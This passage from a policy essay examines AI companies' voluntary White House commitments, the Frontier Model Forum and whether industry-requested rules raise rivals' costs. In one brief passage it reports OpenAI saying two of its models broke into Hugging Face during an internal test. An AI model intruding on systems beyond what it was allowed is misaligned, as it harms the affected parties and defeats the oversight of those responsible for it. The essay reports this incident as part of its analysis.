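The drafts of the July text would be better evidence, because the published text doesn't show who asked for what. If White House officials proposed the scope clause because they cared mainly about future models, the companies simply accepted a convenient offer. If an early draft covered existing products and the companies had it changed, the clause looks much more like self-protection, particularly if they gave no safety reason for exempting image generators.

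It would also help to know whether experts without ties to the companies, working separately, chose similar definitions. *Frontier AI Regulation* can't answer this because its authors worked together. Some of them preferred to define frontier AI by whether a project aimed at new and broad capabilities, which would have meant regulators didn't have to judge danger first. If most of the company employees had preferred one definition and most of the academics the other, that would suggest that employers' interests had shaped their views, but the paper doesn't report who preferred which.

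A company's motives are easier to judge when its own models reach a threshold it supported. A company that backed 10^26 operations as a sensible measure of danger might later have good technical reasons to want a higher threshold, since testing may show that models of that size are harmless. In that case, it should be able to produce the test results. If it asks for a higher threshold without them, just as its next model is about to pass the old one, self-interest is the likelier explanation.

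## The founding of the Frontier Model Forum

The second of the eight White House commitments was to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards and exchanging information about dangers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after making the commitments.

The four companies almost certainly began planning the Forum before they signed the voluntary commitments, because companies of that size could hardly have agreed on aims, membership rules and a joint text in five days. The joint announcement, as Anthropic published it, does not describe this planning, but it cannot have gone far, because the founders still had to write a charter, arrange funding and set up a board. They also planned to consult governments and civil society on the Forum's design "in the coming weeks".

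It is therefore unclear whose idea the Forum was. If the White House asked for it, the companies took on a new duty and quickly began to carry it out. But they may already have been setting it up when they offered it as a pledge, in which case they promised only what they had already chosen to do.

### Aims and membership rules

The founders gave the Forum four aims:

1. to advance research on AI safety, including independent and standardised evaluations;
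2. to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models;
3. to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies;
4. to support applications that help with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

The fourth aim closely follows the White House pledge on society's great challenges. The founders planned to spend the first year on the other three aims, starting with a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks.

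To join, an organisation had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and be willing to take part in joint projects. The founders planned an executive board to lead the work and an advisory board, with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", through which outsiders could help guide strategy.

The membership rules later became more demanding. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for managing those risks, support outside evaluations and help fund the Forum for at least three years. It must also show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". The White House commitments contain no such condition. The Forum's requirement is still weak, because a company has to show only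 that a delay is possible, and it presents its evidence to a body that its competitors run.

### What the founders gained

The Forum let four competitors speak to governments together on the points they agreed on. They disagreed on the most important legal question of that summer, whether to create an agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI and Microsoft had backed such an agency, while Google opposed a "Department of AI". In their announcement, the founders endorsed "appropriate guardrails" but no particular law. Because the Forum was confined to technical practice, they could cooperate without settling that disagreement.

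Speaking jointly probably benefited Anthropic most, since it gave a two-year-old start-up equal billing with two of the largest companies in the world. Google and Microsoft already had large policy staffs, so they more likely benefited from being associated with two laboratories that talked a great deal about safety.

All four also gained a say in standards, because officials often use industry practice as a template. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a May 2025 paper on biosafety thresholds, which sets out when a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum presents these thresholds as an emerging industry consensus. If a legislature adopted them, the Forum's members would already know how to comply, unlike other developers.

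Third, the companies gained a lawful place to compare safety practices. Competition law makes companies wary of private talks with their rivals, but such talks can improve safety. For example, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards) often works on several companies' models, so a company that discovers one can help the others fix it before criminals find it.

### A lobby or a safety body

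On the day of the launch, Confino (2023) suggested in Fortune that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby" and described it as a trade organisation formed to help craft new regulations. The founders described it as a safety body. In the announcement, Brad Smith of Microsoft called it a vital step towards "advancing AI responsibly", and Anna Makanju of OpenAI said that realising AI's benefits required oversight and governance. When Fortune asked for comment, three of the founders referred it to the announcement and Anthropic did not reply.

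Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any organisation's attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He assumed that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist. He still expected legislators to use the Forum, though cautiously, because people who built a system know things about it that outsiders cannot. In his view, companies bring knowledge and research money, while regulators have the power to make the rules and the responsibility to prevent undue influence.

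The Frontier Model Forum is legally a trade body. Its *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such organisations may lobby freely on matters that concern their members, whereas charities may lobby only to a limited extent. The Forum states that it "does not engage in lobbying", but its tax status does not require this policy, so its board of member-company representatives could presumably change it.

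The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, repeated the policy when he testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he said he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures, then listed several priorities for policymakers. He said they should strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and explain when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public.

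His members would have welcomed all of this, and also his warning about adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one without its owner's permission. He told the subcommittee that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless the government also dealt with distillation. He gave a good security reason: the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. But a cheap copy also takes customers from the company that paid to develop the original.

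The Forum had addressed policymakers before. Its *Updates* page lists a response to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, dated 14 March 2025, the day after OpenAI submitted its own. US disclosure law generally does not treat congressional testimony or replies to public requests for comment as lobbying contacts, so the Forum can do both and still say that it doesn't lobby, although it does lobby in Fagan's broader sense.

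But the companies do not seem to rely mainly on the Forum to influence laws. OpenAI lobbied on the AI Act and asked for federal preemption under its own name, and Google published its own proposals. Acting alone, each company could ask for exactly what it wanted, which a joint body with divided members could not do. The Forum is more likely to influence laws through the technical knowledge that Fagan described, and a ban on lobbying does little to limit that.

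### The Forum's output

In October 2023 the Forum appointed Meserole, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It also announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research, partly funded by philanthropists. In June 2026 Meserole told the House that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. That amount is useful to academic researchers but very small for the companies, roughly a tenth of the estimated cost of computation for one training run at the executive order's threshold. The fund is weak evidence that the companies cared about safety, because a company with no real concern about it could easily have paid its share for the publicity.

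Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. The Forum said both had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in their development process. Nick Clegg of Meta said the Forum would let the company continue its work on a "safer and open AI ecosystem", referring to its practice of publishing model weights. Members therefore did not have to follow the closed approach of OpenAI and Anthropic.

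| Plan in July 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Advisory board with diverse backgrounds | The Forum's account of its governance lists a director and a board of members' representatives, and no advisory board |
| Public library of evaluations and benchmarks | Public guides to evaluation, and some test datasets that members developed under a confidential agreement |
| Trusted channels between companies, governments and others | An agreement among members only, from March 2025 |
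| Support for work on society's great challenges | Not among the Forum's three current mandates |

According to the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications, it published only two issue briefs in its first year, one on red-teaming and one on measuring the computation used in training. By the middle of 2026 it had published at least a dozen more, on subjects such as security, biological risk and AI agents. Four have "preliminary" in their titles. A series of technical reports compares companies' safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would make a model too risky without extra precautions.

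The Forum deserves only part of the credit for those frameworks. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish them, and the Forum counted 12 that had done so when it introduced its series of reports in 2025. The reports could help the remaining companies write better frameworks. None of the Forum's three mandates (identifying best practices, advancing the science and helping people share information) includes checking whether a member follows its own framework.

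The sharing agreement is probably the Forum's most distinctive achievement. All of its members signed it in March 2025, after about a year of work with their lawyers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists the three kinds of information it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data;
- threats, such as evidence that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model;
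- abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Before the agreement, the Forum had tried a more modest version. For example, it helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum's *Progress Update* contains no figures and does not identify any attack that a shared warning prevented. The text of the agreement is not public. In an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one commenter said that without the text it was impossible to tell how the Forum would enforce the agreement, "if at all". The commenter was still glad the Forum existed, because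 companies might share sensitive research with each other that they would be unwilling to publish.

Secrecy is reasonable here, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings and how quickly members acted on them without revealing the jailbreaks themselves. For now, outsiders cannot verify the benefits it claims.

In April 2026, according to a secondhand account of a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share methods of detecting when Chinese companies distill their models. This is the clearest known use of the Forum that year, and it served both the members' safety interests and their commercial ones. Companies may cooperate readily against people who copy their products even if they find it hard to cooperate on slowing down or on stricter tests.

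The Forum has been cautious about cooperation with governments. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described how a developer might tell a government agency about a new model ability or early red-teaming results. The exchange would be voluntary, and both sides would agree on what was useful to share. The developer could therefore withhold a finding that might lead to a new rule.

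### The companies outside

Six of the seven July signatories now belong to the Forum. The exception is Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. None of the nine later signatories is a member, nor are xAI, the French developer Mistral or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

A warning shared among only six companies doesn't protect the users of other developers' models, and a criminal whom one company blocks can turn to a developer that never heard about him. Forum members scored highest on the White House pledges in Wang and colleagues' study, so developers outside the Forum may have the most to learn from it. The Forum seems to recognise the problem, and in February 2026 it planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

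The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how much that plan would still leave out. Hugging Face hosts other people's AI models, and it was neither a Forum member nor a frontier developer. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Several days later, OpenAI said that two of its own models had broken in during an internal test, as reported in Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. If OpenAI had warned its fellow members through the Forum's channel, the warning would not have reached Hugging Face.

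Hugging Face had tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Nvidia then formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders' hands* (2026) lists Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face among its 27 founding members. SpaceX also joined, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. The alliance argues that security should not depend on a few closed systems, a position that also benefits Nvidia's business because open models run on its chips. When the Forum presents its members' view of safe practice as the industry's, officials should remember that much of the industry disagrees.

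Three of the Forum's four founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are planning a standards body for AI. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, an approach Google had proposed earlier in the year. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they now intended to proceed without it and hoped to launch by early 2027.

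The new body proposed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would set practical benchmarks for their public safety commitments and might test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Forum does not hold its members to their commitments in this way. It would probably struggle to start doing so because Meta has a seat on its board, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products.

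## Raising rivals' costs

A rule that costs a company money can still leave it better off if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It could explain why some leading AI companies asked for strict rules and not just mild or clear ones, a request that forestalling and the wish for certainty explain poorly.

### How a costly rule can pay

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells cheaply until its competitors give up. The large firm loses money faster than its smaller rivals and may never earn it back. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, because rivals with higher costs quickly produce less, and it profits even if none of them closes. It also doesn't need more money than they have. One of their examples was a mandatory product standard, which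 might exclude rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

Even a uniform rule can raise rivals' costs more than a dominant firm's own. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage contract that raised costs more for small firms, which relied on labour, than for dominant firms, which relied more on machinery.

Their model has one leader and many small rivals. The leader sets the price. Each rival is too small to affect the price and produces until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The leader sells to the remaining customers. If a rule raises the rivals' cost of producing each unit, they supply less, and the leader can sell its usual amount at a higher price. The leader profits from the rule if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

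The size of the price rise depends partly on how easily customers can do without the product. In a simple version of the model, customers buy *b* fewer units for each 1 that the price goes up, rivals supply *s* more, and the rule adds *k* to the rivals' cost per unit. If the leader keeps selling the same amount, then

rise in price = k × s ÷ (s + b)

Suppose the leader sells 100 units, *b* is 10, *s* is 30, and the rule adds 4 to the rivals' cost per unit and 1 to the leader's. The price rises by 3. Customers buy 30 fewer units, and the rivals supply 30 fewer, because their cost per unit has risen by 1 more than the price. The leader still sells 100 units, so its revenue rises by 300, its costs by 100 and its profit by 200.

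| Invented case | Rise in rivals' unit cost | Rise in price | Rise in leader's unit cost | Leader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule binds everyone | 4 | 3 | 1 | 200 |
| The rule binds everyone, but customers leave more easily (*b* is 90) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The leader already meets the standard | 4 | 3 | 0 | 300 |
| The law exempts the rivals | 0 | 0 | 1 | −100 |

The third case resembles OpenAI's position in 2023 on a law requiring red-teaming, which it already did.

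A rule that enriches the leading company can still be a good one. Salop and Scheffman conclude that a strategy lowers total welfare if it raises costs and prices without increasing demand, but they count only the gains and losses of firms and their customers. An AI safety rule might mainly benefit people who never use a chatbot, by preventing an epidemic that a chatbot could have helped to start.

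### Exempting small rivals

In the last row of the table, the law exempts the small rivals. Their costs don't change, so the price doesn't rise, and the leader loses 100 because it pays 1 more for each of its 100 units. A company that wanted to burden its small competitors should therefore oppose exempting them, but Altman told the Senate that small companies and open-source projects should have room to work.

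However, an exempt company becomes subject to the rule if it grows. Suppose a small rival could earn 30 by building a frontier model, which would reduce the leader's profit by 150. If complying with the rule would cost the rival 40, it will stay small. The leader still loses 100 from its own compliance, but it avoids losing 150, so the rule leaves it 50 better off. A threshold can thus protect the leading companies from challengers even though small companies pay nothing while they stay below it.

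Safety rules are more likely to work by driving out small firms or deterring them from entering than by raising prices. Testing a model costs about the same whether it serves a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the test adds almost nothing to the cost of serving one more. Salop and Scheffman write that a large enough increase in average costs can make some small firms leave an industry and others decide not to enter it.

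The threshold may also come to cover companies that aren't trying to reach the frontier. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the cost of a given AI capability falls about tenfold within roughly a year. Even if regulators don't lower it, a threshold set at today's frontier will therefore soon cover many more models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply.

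Ball would rather regulate companies than models. The draft federal bill of June 2026 did so in part, since its duties applied only to developers that built the most powerful models and had annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up could have built a frontier model and begun selling it before it had to hire an auditor. If the companies wanted to keep out challengers, they should have preferred a threshold based on computation to one based on revenue.

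### The accusation and the Google memo

In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and a number of open-source developers accused leading AI companies of seeking regulation that would protect them from competition. Open-source AI developers usually publish their models' weights for others to use and modify. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that most people who speak of regulatory capture in AI mean the kind the economist George Stigler described in 1971, in which established firms support strict rules, such as licensing, to block new competitors.

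Some of the accusers had interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations that seem to serve the accuser, and their examples include statements by LeCun, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. LeCun's employer was releasing model weights, and Hugging Face hosts other people's models, so both stood to lose from rules that made such releases harder. This doesn't make the accusation false, but it deserves the same scrutiny as the companies' own stated concerns.

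The best-known evidence that the companies feared open models is an internal Google memo. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and reported that it circulated there in early April. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Google's chief executive met Vice President Harris at the White House the same day.

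Sernau argued that Google and OpenAI had been watching each other while "a third faction", open source, overtook both. Meta had launched its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights. Volunteers then improved it very quickly. They relied heavily on low-rank adaptation, a method that adjusts a finished model by training a small set of additional numbers instead of changing all the original ones. Each adjustment cost about $100 and took less than a day. A group from several universities trained one LLaMA variant, Vicuna, for $300 and claimed that it was roughly as good as Google's chatbot Bard, though Sernau doubted their method of comparison. In another test, people preferred the open model Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time.

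He concluded that few customers would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the small rivals could supply a close substitute at almost no cost, which limited what the leaders could charge. The memo shows that, weeks before Altman's testimony, someone at a leading company saw a commercial threat that regulation might have removed.

But Sernau advised Google to cooperate with open-source developers and to publish the weights of some small models itself. He did not propose regulation. The memo was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad said that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Google's later conduct doesn't fit the accusation well either, because in June 2023 it opposed a new AI agency, even though licensing by such an agency was the proposal most likely to restrict powerful open models.

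### Licensing and the voluntary pledges

Licensing could have kept out even competitors that could afford ordinary compliance costs. Altman had suggested that licence holders might have to adopt certain safeguards on deployment. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computation, so a developer that released its model's weights could not have guaranteed those safeguards however much it spent.

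But a licence for frontier models would have done little to hold back the competitors that worried Sernau, and it would have applied to OpenAI's own next model. Vicuna and Koala were small models, far below any threshold Altman had in mind, so the volunteers who made them would not have needed a licence.

A licensing requirement might still have affected the volunteers indirectly. Most of their work in early 2023 built on LLaMA, which Meta had trained. If a licence had stopped Meta from publishing a much stronger successor, open-source developers would have had to train a comparable model themselves or do without one. They could already train models on a modest scale. According to the memo, the community no longer depended on LLaMA by the end of March, because the chip company Cerebras had trained an open version of GPT-3's design from scratch. But that design dated from 2020, and the copy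 was a poor substitute for a frontier model.

The theory therefore fits licensing reasonably well as a way to protect frontier companies from future challengers, but badly as a way to suppress the cheap models of 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft, which asked for licences, had the leading model to protect. A statute would also have offered lasting protection. Salop and Scheffman observe that a firm can often make a cost-raising strategy irreversible, and so more credible than a temporary price cut.

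The White House commitments, by contrast, bound only the companies that signed them. A competitor that stayed out had no new costs, so a company that signed was in the position of the leader in the table's last row, with higher costs but no higher price. The pledges don't suggest an attack on open models either. The security pledge covered the weights of unreleased models, so a signatory could still publish a model's weights when it released the model. Meta signed in July, and Stability AI, known for its open image generator, signed in September.

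The pledges could have raised rivals' costs only if they later became compulsory. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that such announcements "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". Another thought that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that competitors would have to match them at no extra cost to the large companies. *Law Proofing the Future* similarly argues that dominant firms present their internal procedures as "best practices" and promote them as standards, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or a different technical approach will struggle to comply.

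A signatory that planned to raise its rivals' costs would then have had to support a law making the pledges binding on them. OpenAI asked for a law in 2023, but by 2025 it wanted federal testing to be voluntary, which would have let its competitors skip it.

### Compliance costs and training costs

Compliance costs keep a challenger out only if they are large compared with its other costs. An economist at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that the idea of a regulatory barrier "just simply doesn't apply" to "billion-dollar training runs". As with the compute threshold, a company that can pay for such a run can also pay to comply.

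Suppose, purely for illustration, that testing, auditing and reporting on a model cost $5 million.

| Model | Training cost | Compliance cost as a share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, according to the Google memo | $300 | More than 16,000 times as much |
| A large Google model, according to the same memo | $10 million | 50% |
| A model at the 10^26 threshold, by the estimate in *Frontier AI Regulation* | $100 million | 5% |
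| The training run the economist had in mind | $1 billion | 0.5% |

For any developer that the 2026 draft bill covered, $5 million would have been less than 1% of annual revenue. Even if compliance cost ten times as much, it would add only 5% to the cost of a billion-dollar model. Applying the same rule to every developer, however, would end projects like Vicuna. The exemption for small developers therefore matters far more than the exact cost of an audit, and a company that wanted to use compliance costs against open-source developers would have fought to keep them covered by the law.

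California's privacy law also shows why exemptions matter. An official assessment in 2019, cited in *Law Proofing the Future*, found that small firms were likely to bear a disproportionate share of the cost of complying with the state's Consumer Privacy Act. A legal team that costs every company the same takes up much more of a small company's budget.

The economist's argument leaves out the main danger of licensing, which is refusal or delay. OpenAI would have faced the same danger, but it had other products to sell while it waited and years of dealings with officials. A newcomer might have had neither, and its investors would have known this when deciding whether to fund the training run. So even if tests and reports were cheap, the agency's discretion could have discouraged challengers.

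### What policy experts observed

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most worked in the United States and a few in Europe. The researchers kept the interviewees anonymous so they could speak freely, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked which policies the industry wanted and how it tried to get them, then sorted the answers into themes.

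Most of the experts worried that the industry would bring about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them, the economist and a think tank executive, doubted that it was happening. The executive said that AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not made their products commercially successful. That reason would no longer apply once they had large revenues to protect.

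The experts disagreed about why a company would ask for regulation. One thought that some companies might really consider public safety a priority. Another suspected that companies supported rules when a competitor was doing something unpopular. A third said that some companies might be sincere, but that others with more selfish aims could take over their proposals, deliberately or by accident, so a sincere request for safety rules could still become a barrier to competition.

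| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information becomes public | 9 |
| Social and intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviewer showed the experts a list of methods and asked which mattered most, so these numbers partly reflect what was on the list. The examples are more informative. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two of the European experts said that larger companies might have more control over those associations. A company that wanted the law to burden its rivals would be expected to use such influence to support regulation. A third European expert described industry attempts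 to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute thresholds. Both changes would have exempted developers that the Act might otherwise have covered, including the leading companies' competitors.

The study is limited evidence of motive because it is small, it includes no one from inside the companies, and the experts were describing lobbying in general rather than explaining the requests made in 2023. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Still, the experts watched the lobbying closely, some from inside Congress, and few saw an attempt to shut out competitors.

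News coverage suggests the same. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examined 100 news articles and found 249 instances of methods by which the industry influences or evades regulation. The arguments that most often accompanied them all favoured fewer rules: that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter touch. The paper does not measure how much capture occurs, and it defines capture broadly enough to include breaking copyright or labour law, so the count is better evidence of the industry's public arguments than of its success.

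### How often technology companies seek barriers

Ball is sceptical of a central AI regulator but rejects one common reason for opposing it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for regulatory barriers against competition, and that large technology companies have more often made clever use of existing rules. His example is Amazon, which, according to the legal scholar Lina Khan, grew as if its founder had mapped the antitrust laws and planned a route around them.

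This is a reason to start out somewhat doubtful of the accusation, but Ball gives only one example, and Amazon's skill at avoiding old laws doesn't show how often other companies sought new ones. Senators also remarked at the time that the requests of 2023 were unusual, so the industry's past habits may not help explain them.

*Law Proofing the Future*, by Gregory Dickinson, takes a more suspicious view. It argues that technology companies that promptly call for regulation often help to write it and turn public fears into "private moats". Its main example is the California privacy law. In 2018 a wealthy property developer was funding a ballot initiative on privacy, and state legislators hurried to pass their own law before voters could approve his. Industry lobbyists, who according to Dickinson wanted to shape the law rather than kill it, supplied some of the language and softened the requirements.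 An early draft defined personal information so broadly that it threatened many small advertising companies, while the largest platforms could argue that their own practices fell outside it.

He does not accuse anyone of bad faith, and he accepts that the law gave people real new rights. But in his account, the technology companies were trying to make a privacy law that was coming anyway less burdensome, not asking for one. That is closer to forestalling than to raising rivals' costs, and any advantage over small competitors may have been a welcome side effect. Ball and Dickinson can both be right, because companies may seldom seek new barriers and still benefit from the rules they help write.

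Birhane and colleagues report that by the middle of the decade, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and one of the accusers, Andreessen Horowitz, had helped found a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Brockman had represented OpenAI at the White House when it signed the commitments. His part in the fund doesn't establish OpenAI's position, and he may have changed his mind since then. Still, the alliance is some evidence that he hadn't wanted regulation to keep start-ups out, because Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups.

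OpenAI made its clearest request for a rule against a competitor in March 2025. According to Dickinson's summary, OpenAI called the Chinese developer DeepSeek "state-controlled" and recommended that the US government ban its models, in the same submission that asked for relief from state laws. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so its models were the kind of cheap substitute that Sernau had warned Google about. A ban would have placed no burden on OpenAI. There were security arguments for it, and OpenAI may have believed them, but the request fits the theory much better than the 2023 licensing proposal, which would have required OpenAI to get permission for its next model.

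## Reputation and commercial return

A company that signs a voluntary pledge takes on costs that rivals that don't sign avoid. It can still benefit overall if signing makes customers, employees or officials trust it more. That would be an ordinary commercial reason to sign, even when no law is coming.

### What a safety pledge can earn

The most obvious return comes from business customers. A hospital that buys access to a language model can't inspect how the developer tested it, and whoever chose the supplier may have to defend the choice if something goes wrong. The choice is easier to defend if the supplier made its promises at the White House. Several companies that signed in September, such as Salesforce and IBM, sell mainly to businesses, so association with the White House may have mattered more to them than the pledges.

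Governments are also large customers, and officials who negotiated a pledge might prefer to buy from companies that signed it. Neither version of the White House commitments included such a preference, but OpenAI's 2025 proposal for a voluntary federal partnership did.

A reputation for care can also help with recruitment. Few people know how to build frontier models, and those who worry about the technology may turn down a better-paid job at a laboratory they don't trust. Investors benefit if a company is less likely to cause a scandal or lose a lawsuit. Officials are more likely to listen to a company they regard as responsible, as Altman's warm reception in the Senate suggests. He earned that reception, however, by asking for regulation two months before any company signed the pledges.

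Some of these people are easier to impress than others. A purchasing manager may only check whether a company's name is on the list, while a researcher considering a job can ask former colleagues how the company behaves. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. They found a considerable gap between the companies' ethics practices and their product decisions, over which ethics staff had no authority. Staff made progress by arguing that a change would satisfy regulators or improve the product's quality. The quality argument is partly commercial, so these companies evidently saw some market value in safety work. Neither argument was enough for concerns beyond compliance and quality.

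### When a promise tells buyers anything

The economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of costly signals implies that a safety claim is informative only if a careless company would lose by making it.

Suppose that half of all developers are careful. A hospital would pay 100 for a careful developer's model and 40 for a careless one's. If it can't tell them apart, it pays the average, 70. An outside auditor then offers a safety certificate. A careful developer has already done most of the work and spends 10 to pass, while a careless one would have to spend 70. In a separate case, developers are offered a pledge that costs any of them 1 to sign and that nobody checks. In both cases, the hospital assumes that a developer without the certificate or pledge is careless.

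| What the developer does | What a careful developer keeps | What a careless developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the certificate | 90 | 30 |
| Goes without the certificate | 40 | 40 |
| Signs the unchecked pledge | 69 | 69 |
| Refuses to sign the pledge | 40 | 40 |

The hospital can rely on the certificate because only careful developers get it, but it learns nothing from a pledge that every developer signs, so it goes on paying 70. The pledge leaves all the developers slightly worse off, but each would do even worse by refusing to sign. A company can therefore have a sound commercial reason to sign a pledge that earns it nothing, because staying out would look bad.

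Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), list four conditions that an industry programme must meet before membership can work as a signal:

- Something must keep poor performers out, usually rules that cost them too much to follow.
- Good performers must find membership worth the cost.
- Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance.
- Outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms.

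The White House commitments easily met the second condition, since they included little that careful developers weren't already doing. They partly met the fourth, because a dissatisfied customer can switch to another developer. But they provided for no auditor, and the text didn't require a company to show a safety record before joining, though the company may have needed the administration's agreement.

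Outsiders can still learn something from an unaudited promise if a company that breaks it is likely to be found out. Signing is riskier for a careless company, which is more likely to break the promise and be caught. The chance of being caught varies greatly between pledges. Anyone can look up whether a company pays outsiders for finding flaws, but hardly anyone outside can tell how many employees have access to its model weights. A company that signed mainly for its reputation should therefore have kept the easily checked pledges better than the others.

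### How firms share a reputation

A company that has done nothing wrong can still suffer for a competitor's mistake. The economist Jean Tirole argued in 1996 that groups acquire a collective reputation because outsiders can't observe each member's behaviour clearly. Barnett and King cite earlier research in which a drug recall by one company reduced the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

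Researchers call this a reputation commons, by analogy with a shared fishery. Each firm can damage it, but the others bear part of the loss, so each has too little reason to protect it. An industry code can help by making every member more careful. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a reputation commons differs from a fishery because a trade association can also protect its members by changing what people think of them, for example through advertising.

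According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government think lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe. AI was acquiring that reputation in 2023, and the public could understandably have blamed chatbots in general if one had helped someone make a weapon. The large, well-known developers had the most to lose. Chemical companies adopted their code to calm fears that other people had raised, but in AI, oddly, some executives were themselves telling Congress how dangerous their technology could become.

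### What happened in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the American chemical industry was already falling, and the share of people with a favourable view of it dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

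Responsible Care was much more detailed than the White House commitments, with ten principles and six codes that contained over 100 management practices. But it had some of the same weaknesses. The codes required companies to follow certain practices without setting targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but didn't specify how large they had to be, and King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress every year and reported it to the association, which had not expelled anyone for falling short.

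King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies did. They used the government's register of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996, which gave them data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Their method had three main steps:

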